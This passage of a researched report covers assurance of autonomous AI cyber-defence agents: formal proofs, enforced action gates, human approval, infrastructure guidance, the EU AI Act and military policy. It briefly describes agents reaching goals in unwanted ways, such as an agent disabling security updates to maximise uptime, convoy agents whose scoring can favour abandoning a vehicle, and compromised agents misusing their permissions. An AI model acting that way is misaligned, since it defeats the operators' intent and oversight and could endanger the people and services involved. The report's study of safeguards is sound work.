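| Patch that only closes an attack path | Still valid if it covered the worst attacker | Still valid, but stricter than necessary | Still valid |

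The last row follows from Hsain and Almuhammadi's proof that removing moves from the attacker never shrinks the winning region. Few patches only remove moves, because an update can also add a service or change a default setting.

Rerunning a solver may take only minutes for a small policy. Noticing that something has changed is harder, because office networks gain and lose machines all the time. Nyberg and colleagues designed their policy for changing networks, so it reads a database of machines and connections instead of a fixed list. Removing machines at random had no significant effect on its performance. The policy needs no retraining when a machine disappears, but a proof that assumed 37 machines would not cover a network of 36. An operator could have every inventory change trigger a new check, and require human approval for the defender's actions until the check passes.

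### Can anyone model the world well enough?

Some researchers want to use proofs of this kind for AI systems far more powerful than a network defender. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes combining a world model that describes how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, a specification of what is acceptable, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof that the AI meets the specification in that model.

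Supporters can work with an imperfect model, such as one that allows more behaviour than is possible or uses ranges instead of exact figures. The proof still holds as long as the real system stays within what the model allows. Robust shielding does this on a small scale, and one of its developers, Alessandro Abate, also co-wrote the 2024 proposal. Supporters can also point out that testing rests on assumptions too, often unwritten, while written assumptions can be criticised and monitored. For example, somebody might have checked whether every machine had a sensor if Nyberg and colleagues had listed that as a premise.

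In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argued against the programme. A proof is about symbols, and he thinks nobody can describe the physical world, or measure its current state, in enough detail to support strong guarantees about what an AI will do there. Hicks and colleagues observe that adversaries often exploit designers' assumptions, so model errors in security do not occur at random, which makes Dickson's objection more serious. Widening the model does not easily solve this, because a model that allows everything an ingenious adversary might try may leave the defender with no winning strategy.

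Since 2024, machine-written proofs have weakened the objection that proofs take too much expert labour. Murray developed the theory and its formal proofs with Claude Code and ChatGPT, and the Rocq proof checker verified them. A language model also wrote Tether's proofs in Lean. Murray still had to check by hand that the definitions, axioms and main theorems meant what they should, and the certifier used in the experiments is a separate Python program that nobody has proved correct. Proofs that take less labour leave people more time for this checking, but a proof checker cannot establish whether a definition matches a real network.

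Dickson's objection is stronger for claims that involve more of the world. It is fairly weak against "Secret data never enters the agent's text", which depends on correct labels and a correct record of file operations, both of which engineers can test thoroughly. It is convincing against "The factory keeps running", which requires a model of the plant, its staff and everyone who might attack it. For the many claims in between, researchers can run a direct test on a cyber range by proving a limit on a defender's behaviour, giving the model to skilled human attackers, and counting how often they make the defender break the limit.

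## What must be shown before use in critical infrastructure?

Operators of water, gas and power networks need to show that the service will keep running with a security agent in place, which is one of the hardest things to prove about such an agent. Neither the main government guidance nor the European Union's AI Act requires a formal proof of this. The security agencies ask for narrow permissions, human approval, staged testing and a way to return to manual control, and leave each operator to decide how much evidence is enough.

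### What differs in operational technology

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), published by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight partner agencies, uses the word "safety" only for physical safety. An office can restore a deleted file from a backup, but a water utility cannot recall over-chlorinated water that has left the works, and restoring the dosing controller does not help people who have already drunk the water.

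Plant operators usually put availability first, while office security teams often put confidentiality first and so will take a machine offline to stop a leak. CISA and its partners do not rank the two, but their table of ten AI risks lists lost availability as a consequence of five and does not list lost confidentiality for any.

Much plant equipment is old and lacks standard data formats and computing power, so a defender may be able to monitor less of a plant than of an office network. Control systems also have strict deadlines, so a language model would be too slow to review each command from a controller that adjusts a valve every second.

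The agencies sort systems by the Purdue model, which runs from sensors and valves at level 0 to business networks at levels 4 and 5. They place autonomous defence and most uses of language models at the top two levels. They also prefer designs in which the plant pushes data out and nothing outside has standing access to the plant. An agent that gets its data this way can watch every controller but cannot isolate any. This is a strong action limit, and a technician can check it by inspecting the cabling and the firewall. Letting the agent act inside the plant requires opening a route in, which an attacker who takes over the agent can also use.

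### What the security agencies ask for

CISA and its partners write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in critical infrastructure. They advise operators to limit AI control without a person in the loop, because problems can escalate before anyone notices. Operators should also set thresholds at which the plant returns to conventional automation. Testing should start on purpose-built equipment, move to realistic hardware outside production, and only then reach the live plant.

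More recent advice covers agents in general. Australia's national cyber security centre and five other agencies wrote *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (ASD's ACSC, 2026), which NSA (2026) announced on 30 April. It describes five kinds of risk:

- **Privilege:** An agent has more access than its job needs. In one example, an attacker compromises a minor tool used by a procurement agent and can then approve payments.
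- **Design and configuration:** Software checks permissions only at start-up, so the agent keeps acting on an approval that is out of date.
- **Behaviour:** The agent reaches its goal in a way nobody wanted. An agent told to maximise uptime might disable security updates because they cause reboots.
- **Structure:** One agent's error spreads to others that trust its output.
- **Accountability:** Several agents contribute to a decision, and nobody can establish afterwards which one caused the mistake.

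The uptime example is especially relevant to a plant, where availability is the goal an operator would be most likely to set.

ASD's ACSC and its partners want each agent to have its own cryptographic identity, the least access its task requires, and temporary credentials for high-impact actions. A central service should check every request when it arrives, and no agent should be able to change its own privileges. Designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need human approval. High-impact actions should always need it, and a person should review any request to delete logs before it is carried out. Autonomy should grow in phases and shrink after failures, but the agencies give no error rate or number of runs that would justify the next phase.

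Neither group of agencies asks for formal verification. The closest they come is the central service that checks every request. It functions as a reference monitor, so an operator could try to verify it. The 2026 guidance also suggests having a second agent check new tasks against the rule set. This adds a safeguard, but nobody can currently prove it correct.

The agencies concede that weaknesses in current evaluation methods make reliable validation of agents "nearly impossible", and conclude that organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Isolating a plant controller is not low-risk, so the guidance advises against letting an agent do it. The difficulty of validation could also be an argument for proofs, but the agencies do not make that argument. Both documents are advisory, so an operator can lawfully ignore them.

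ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend using System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to find hazards by examining how each command could cause harm. The table shows this analysis for isolating a water tank's controller.

| Problem with the command | Possible result |
|---|---|
| Nobody gives it | The intruder keeps control of the inlet valve |
| Someone gives it in the wrong conditions | The valve is open, the level readings stop arriving, and the tank overflows |
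| It comes too late | The controller keeps running with settings the intruder has changed |
| It lasts too long | Water rises past the rim before anyone reconnects the controller |

The second row gives a rule that a gate could enforce: never isolate this controller while its inlet valve is open. STPA helps engineers find the rules worth proving, but it does not prove anything by itself.

### Does the EU AI Act cover a security agent?

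The AI Act sets binding requirements for high-risk systems, including AI intended as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Providers must manage risks, control the quality of training data, keep technical documentation, allow human oversight, and achieve suitable accuracy and cybersecurity. None of these requirements specifically calls for a formal proof.

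The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, partly because technical standards were late. Systems already on the market by the new date, and later copies of the same model, are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A private utility could therefore run an agent for years without these duties applying, unless an update, such as a new language model, counts as a significant change.

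It is unclear whether a security agent is a safety component. Under recital 55 in the Act's preamble, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, components intended solely for cybersecurity should not qualify. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page gives an example outside the high-risk category, software that monitors a power grid's networks for intrusions. But that software only alerts staff, and it operates separately from the systems that control the grid. An agent that isolates controllers does more than alert staff, and it acts on the control systems themselves.

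The amended Act's definition of a safety component also includes a component whose failure or malfunction endangers people or property. Wrongly isolating a system can flood a pumping station, so an agent that can isolate systems seems to meet the definition, even if its only purpose is cybersecurity. In EU law, a recital helps interpret an article but cannot override it, which favours treating the agent as high-risk. A vendor could reply that recital 55 explains the term the article defines.

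The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) do not settle the matter, because they are not binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. According to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, the draft covers only components that directly protect the infrastructure, so it is narrower than the amended definition. It also limits the category to operators officially designated as critical entities, so the same agent could be high-risk at a large utility but not at a small one. A cautious utility would prepare for the high-risk duties before letting an agent act inside the plant, since it needs most of the documentation and oversight anyway.

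### Failure rates and learned components

Engineers who design plant safety systems already work to numerical targets. IEC 61508, the general international standard for functional safety, has four safety integrity levels (SILs), each of which sets a target for how rarely a safety function must fail. The target is an average probability of failure when needed for functions that act at most once a year, and a rate of dangerous failures per hour for those that act more often or continuously.

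| Level | Probability of failing when needed | Dangerous failures per hour | Testing needed without a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-5}$ | 34 years |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | $10^{-7}$ to $10^{-6}$ | 340 years |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-7}$ | 3,400 years |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | $10^{-9}$ to $10^{-8}$ | 34,000 years |

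The last column applies the $3/n$ rule for clean test runs to the highest hourly rate each level allows. It is not part of the standard, but it shows why testing alone cannot support such a claim.

Failure rates are a suitable measure for parts that wear out, such as relays, but not for a learned policy whose inputs an attacker can choose. They are also unsuitable for ordinary software, so IEC 61508 recommends development methods for each safety integrity level (SIL) instead of relying on a measured rate. These methods include formal methods, which the 2010 edition recommends most strongly at SIL 4. That edition also advises against using AI to correct faults at SIL 2 and above.

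ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report, divides AI technology into three classes. Class I can meet existing safety standards. Class II cannot fully meet them, but engineers can identify additional methods to close the gap. For class III, no such methods are known. A small policy with verified rules might qualify for class II, while a large language model would probably be in class III.

The usual solution is to keep the learned component out of the safety function. In the tank, a float switch wired directly to the inlet valve can close it at a set level, whatever the agent does. The agent then needs no SIL, but its mistakes still matter because each one may require the switch to act. Suppose the switch fails once in every 200 times it is needed. If wrongful isolations would cause one overflow a year without the switch, the tank will overflow about once in 200 years with it. If there are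 20 such isolations a year, the tank will overflow about once in ten years, and the switch will no longer meet the once-a-year condition for its target.

### An illustration: a water utility in three stages

In this invented example, a utility with a treatment works, a dozen pumping stations and 200 office laptops wants an agent that investigates alerts and contains intruders.

| Stage | What the agent may do | Evidence needed first |
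|---|---|---|
| Read-only | Search logs and copied plant data, and add notes to alerts | No route leads from the agent into the plant, and copying the data does not slow the plant's network |
| Recommending | Propose actions to a named operator | Six months of notes, with missed attacks and false alarms counted, and a list from plant engineers of machines that must stay connected |
| Acting alone on reversible steps | Isolate an office laptop for four hours, up to five in any hour | 300 consecutive recommendations to isolate laptops with no wrongful one, a proof that the gate enforces the limits, and tests that laptops reconnect even if the agent is off |

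In the read-only stage, every alert still goes to an analyst, because otherwise the agent could effectively dismiss an alert by describing it as harmless.

In the recommending stage, operators may start approving every recommendation. The utility can test for this by inserting a few wrong ones and counting how many the operators reject. It should also hold drills without the agent, since CISA and its partners warn that staff can lose manual skills.

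The 300 error-free recommendations show only that the rate of wrongful isolations is probably below 1%. If the agent isolates 200 laptops a year, it could still isolate two of them by mistake. The utility can accept this for laptops, but not for controllers.

The more useful test assumes that an attacker controls the agent and uses every permission as fast as the gate allows. If the gate lets the agent take five laptops offline an hour, for four hours each, at most 20 are offline at once. That is a tenth of the total, and the water supply continues. If the utility changes the agent's language model, it has to collect the 300 recommendations again, but the limit of 20 laptops still holds.

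The utility can organise all this in an assurance case, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The main claim is that the agent's own actions cannot interrupt the water supply. It depends on four others:

1. The agent can give only the listed commands, within their limits. The evidence is the proof about the gate and a search for routes around it.
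2. No permitted sequence of commands stops the supply. The evidence comes from STPA and tests on spare hardware.
3. Staff can reverse every action without the agent, as drills have shown.
4. Staff will notice if any of these claims stops being true, because every change to the network triggers a new check.

Formal verification mainly supports the first claim, and the second is probably the weakest. For example, the seemingly harmless step of blocking an outside internet address could stop a pump if its controller depends on a vendor's cloud service at that address. CISA and its partners note that some plant devices with built-in AI may need an internet connection to work. The utility therefore requires human approval for address blocks, even though they are easy to reverse.

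### When attacks move faster than approval

An operator could object that waiting for approval gives an intruder time to act. WaterISAC, the US water sector's information-sharing body, warns in *CISA and Partners Publish Guidance on the Principles for the Secure Integration* (2025) that attackers increasingly target operational technology. A small utility may have nobody on duty at night. If an intruder needs ten minutes to reach a controller and the on-call engineer takes 30 to respond, approval comes too late.

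Whether this justifies acting without approval depends on the action. Let $a$ be the number of genuine attacks a year, $q$ the probability that waiting lets one succeed, and $L$ the resulting loss. Let $f$ be the number of wrongful actions a year that a person would have refused, and $D$ the cost of each. If a person would approve every justified action, acting alone is worthwhile when

$$a\,q\,L > f\,D$$

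Suppose there is one attack every ten years, a 50% chance that waiting lets it succeed, and a loss of €2 million if it does. The expected loss from waiting is then €100,000 a year. If the agent takes ten wrongful actions a year, letting it act alone pays only if each costs less than €10,000. Wrongly isolating a laptop would cost far less than that, but isolating a controller would probably cost more if it shut down a treatment plant.

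ASD's ACSC and its partners point out that agents can act faster than people can monitor them, which is another reason for caution. An agent acting in error could disconnect a dozen pumping stations before the on-call engineer has read the first message.

People can also make some decisions in advance. Plant engineers might establish that the plant can run safely for six hours with its link to the office network closed. The operator could then authorise the agent to close the link whenever two independent sensors report an intrusion, up to a set number of times in a given period. The response would take seconds, and the rule is short enough to verify. The agent can close the link from the office side, so it needs no route into the plant. However, it cannot monitor the plant until the link reopens. Closing the link would not stop an intruder already inside the plant, so the utility would still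 need staff who can run the pumps by hand.

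## What must be shown before military use?

If a water utility's security agent fails, staff can run the pumps by hand. But a warship may have no cyber specialist on board and no working link to one ashore, so an agent that needs a specialist's approval may be unable to get it during an attack.

Giving the agent the same permissions whether or not the link works, and limiting them to actions the crew can reverse, is safer than letting it act alone whenever the link is down. Otherwise, an enemy who can jam the link could decide when the agent acts without supervision. The drawback of fixed permissions is that an intruder who can only be stopped by a harsher action stays on the ship's network until the link returns.

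An enemy can also capture equipment and study a copy of the policy. Suppose one observation in a million leads to a forbidden action. CSET measured 4 milliseconds per step for the CAGE 2 winner and its simulator. At that speed, an enemy could try three million random observations in about 3.3 hours and would have a 95% chance of finding the fault. Years of ordinary use might never reveal it, so a clean record is even weaker evidence in military use than in civilian use.

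Weapons add legal duties. The law of war forbids deliberate attacks on civilians, but no sensor reliably identifies civilians, so a gate can't enforce that rule the way it can enforce an approval requirement. It can enforce narrower limits, such as where and when the weapon may fire.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), is the main US policy on autonomous weapons. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected.

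Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before use. Some weapons are exempt from this review, including supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles against incoming missiles and other equipment. In urgent cases the deputy secretary can waive the review, but the waiver does not cover the directive's testing rules.

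Those rules require realistic tests against adversaries who adapt and use countermeasures. Testers must also look for unexpected behaviour and, after a software change, check that critical safety features still work. Every weapon needs a legal review. The directive uses the word "verification" throughout but does not require a mathematical proof.

The directive also sets no failure rate. It requires developers to provide "sufficient confidence" and makes the under secretary for research and engineering responsible for setting minimum thresholds of risk and reliability. Reducing failures means bringing unintended attacks down to an acceptable level while still achieving the mission, so a weapon cannot meet the requirement by never firing.

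Formal methods could support some of these requirements better than others.

| Requirement | What a proof or enforced limit could establish | What would remain open |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks stay within a set area and time | The gate refuses to fire outside them | Whether the position and clock signals are genuine |
| Operators can switch the system off | The "off" command overrides every other command | Whether the command arrives when the enemy is jamming |
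| Safety features survive software changes | The new version satisfies the old specification | Dangers that nobody specified |
| The system works against adaptive adversaries | It stays safe against every attack in the model | Attacks outside the model |
| Operators can exercise appropriate human judgment | Very little | Whether they have the time and information to judge |

The last row is hard to test by any method because, as the Arms Control Association points out, the directive does not define "appropriate levels of human judgment".

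A weapon that cannot stay within its area and time limits must stop the attack or get further instructions from an operator. If its link to the operator is down, it can only stop. Stopping is usually safe for a weapon, but a network defender that stops leaves the intruder free to continue.

### Which rules cover a cyber agent?

The directive excludes "autonomous or semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities", as well as any system that is not a weapon. It therefore covers neither an agent that isolates computers on a warship nor one that attacks enemy networks. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, from the think tank CSIS, describes cyber weapons as exempt under the previous version too.

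The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) requires all AI that the armed forces and intelligence agencies adopt to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. "Controllable" means people can monitor a system's operation and correct it. The memorandum also requires testing and verification, and gave officials 120 days to submit standard methods for both.

Another of its provisions helps keep evidence valid by requiring that no company be able to materially change an AI system the forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. Otherwise, a vendor could replace the language model inside an agent, and every test of the old model would lose its value.

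The UK's main policy on dependable military AI, JSP 936 (November 2024), covers AI across the Ministry of Defence, so it applies to network defenders too. It relies mainly on risk assessment throughout a system's life and on named senior officers who answer for how their organisations use AI.

Written rules do not guarantee compliance. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed officials from 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that four of the ten said their project's requirements did not match the department's principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. The office that teaches these principles had filled three of its ten posts. Some projects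 were at an early stage, and ten are too few to estimate a rate for the whole department.

### Was the directive revised in 2026?

On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered an update of Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by about 3 September, and a review every year after that. In mid-August, *DoW Issuances*, the official list kept by the Department of War (formerly the Department of Defense), still showed the January 2023 text. No new version appears to have become public by early December. The order also called for a classified annex, so part of the new policy may stay secret.

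Two proposals for the update concern what counts as an autonomous weapon. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* would treat the chain of targeting software that leads to a strike as a weapon system in its own right. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* prefers tighter definitions and notes that some weapons can already operate fully autonomously but count as semi-autonomous "by doctrine and policy alone".

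Nothing enforces such a weapon's action limit. Similarly, the AI Security Institute's agents had internet access and only a task description to keep them away from real targets. If software required an operator to select the target before each shot, engineers could verify the limit, and the weapon would be semi-autonomous in practice as well as in name.

### What the UK programme showed

From 2021 to 2025, the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory funded Autonomous Resilient Cyber Defence, a programme to train systems that respond to attacks on military equipment where no human specialist is present. By 2024, the programme had run twenty projects on its more mature ideas, most of which used reinforcement learning.

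One project protected a convoy in which a crewed lorry leads and driverless lorries follow. The attacks included flooding the radio links between vehicles and setting off false fire alarms. About thirty defensive actions were available, divided among several cooperating agents. The agents earned points for the mission's outcome instead of for the state of each computer:

| Outcome for each vehicle | With cargo | Without cargo |
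|---|---|---|
| Arrives on time | 5 | 2 |
| Arrives late | 4 | 2 |
| Does not arrive | 0 | 0 |

This avoids guessing a penalty for every action, but the agents can still score more by making a choice that a commander would reject. If six loaded vehicles all arrive late, the agents get 24 points. If they abandon one and the other five arrive on time, they get 25. With four vehicles, they get 16 points if all arrive late and 15 if they abandon one and the other three arrive on time. The designers probably did not intend the size of the convoy to determine whether abandoning a vehicle scores higher. A commander who never wants to abandon a vehicle would have to set an action limit that forbids it.

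The convoy agents did better than agents that acted at random, but that is a weak baseline, and the tests were simulations. In another simulation, of a ship's propulsion and chilled-water systems, cooperating defenders learned to win more than 95% of the time even when a quarter of the alerts never reached them. However, those alerts were lost at random, and a real intruder would try to suppress the most important ones.

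The programme tested one agent on physical equipment: a small wheeled robot, sensors, laptops and servers. This agent contains an attack, or advises a non-expert how to contain it, until specialists can take over. It responded to a real cyber-attack at machine speed, with actions that the researchers considered comparable to a human defender's. The test is good evidence that a learned defender can work outside a simulator, but it gives little indication of how often such a defender would take a harmful action.

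The programme's evaluation priorities for assurance included explaining an agent's actions, coping with unfamiliar networks, and avoiding new weaknesses that attackers could exploit. Its researchers still considered all of these open problems in 2024.

### Learned pilots inside enforced limits

The US has gone further with aircraft. The Air Force and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, tested software pilots trained by machine learning in the X-62A, an F-16 rebuilt so that software can fly it. They made 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023. By the end, the software was manoeuvring at close range against an F-16 with a human pilot. The X-62A's flight system could take control from the software if the aircraft exceeded preset limits, and safety pilots on board could also switch the software off.

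This is runtime assurance with people as the final backup. It let the teams keep changing the software between flights without first proving each new version safe. The flights are weak evidence about the learned pilots themselves, because even if none had gone wrong, the failure rate could still be as high as 13% per flight.

These tests were possible partly because a safety pilot with enough height could take over and recover the aircraft, and engineers could use the equations of flight to calculate the height needed. In network defence, nobody has comparable equations for an intruder's behaviour, and a crew without a specialist cannot take over from a cyber agent.

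DARPA's Assured Autonomy programme developed proofs and runtime monitors for learned controllers, and its CASTLE programme, which ran from 2022 to 2025, trained cyber agents in realistic network environments. Neither appears to have led to a learned defender in regular use; Rice and colleagues knew of none in 2026.

### What outsiders cannot check

DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that Pentagon officials repeatedly declined to discuss which weapons had gone through review under Directive 3000.09. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how many systems passed or failed, or what evidence the reviewers accepted, which could be stronger than anything published. Human Rights Watch (2023) called for transparent reviews and limited use of waivers, and noted that the directive does not bind the CIA, which has also used armed drones.

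Secrecy has a justification, because an enemy could use a published list of a defender's limits to learn which actions the defender will never take. But secrecy also means that outsiders learn little from failures. In February 2026, a US strike in Iran hit a girls' school that planners had mistaken for a military target, killing more than 100 people. Hindustan Times' *U.S. Was Unprepared for Drone Warfare, Pentagon's Emil Michael Says* reports that the planning involved an AI targeting system and that the US has not released its findings. It is therefore unclear whether the software contributed to the mistake.

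### Does assurance cost too much time?

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said that drone warfare in Ukraine had caught the US "flat-footed". The US stockpile has since grown to about 500,000 drones, while Ukraine expects to build at least eight million in 2026. People who want faster approval argue that a weapon still under review protects nobody, and that an enemy who skips the review gains an advantage.

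US policy has moved in this direction. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, a September 2026 memo on counter-drone systems tells commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of use. Legal reviews should take ten days, and systems can get interim approval if tests suggest a low or manageable risk. Two days later, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth created Project Agincourt to prepare a command for autonomous warfare. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* reports that the project's planned purchasing process emphasises rapid testing and fielding.

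Delay does have a cost, and we can compare it with the harm that a review prevents. Let $b$ be a system's monthly benefit and $h$ the monthly harm from its errors. Suppose the system would serve for 24 months, and a three-month review would halve the errors. The review is worthwhile if

$$21\,(b - 0.5h) > 24\,(b - h)$$

which holds when $h$ is more than about 22% of $b$. If the errors are small and frequent, early trials would show which side of this line a system is on.

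The risk of rare disasters is much harder to judge. If each month has a 0.1% chance of an error whose harm is 1,000 times the monthly benefit, that risk alone makes $h$ equal to $b$, and the review is clearly worthwhile. But testers would need 3,000 months (250 years) without a disaster to show with 95% confidence that the chance is below 0.1%.

An agent allowed to strike back at the source of an attack could cause a disastrous escalation. Attackers often work through other people's machines, so the agent might damage a hospital's server in a neutral country, whose government could take this for a deliberate attack. The agent can also harm its own side without striking back. An enemy who makes traffic appear to come from an ally could trick the agent into cutting that ally off in the middle of an operation. A ban on blocking allied addresses would prevent this, but it would also protect an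 intruder who had broken into an allied machine.

Assurance can be quick if it concentrates on the enforced limit. A gate can stop an agent from sending commands outside its own network, and engineers can verify the gate once and keep it when the agent's policy changes. Such a gate would suit an interim approval because it limits the damage while testing of the policy continues. It barely restricts a defensive agent, which isolates and restores machines inside the network. An agent built to attack other networks cannot work behind this gate and needs a list of permitted targets instead. Engineers could prove that the agent never acts against a machine off the list, but that proof would not establish that every listed machine belongs to the enemy.
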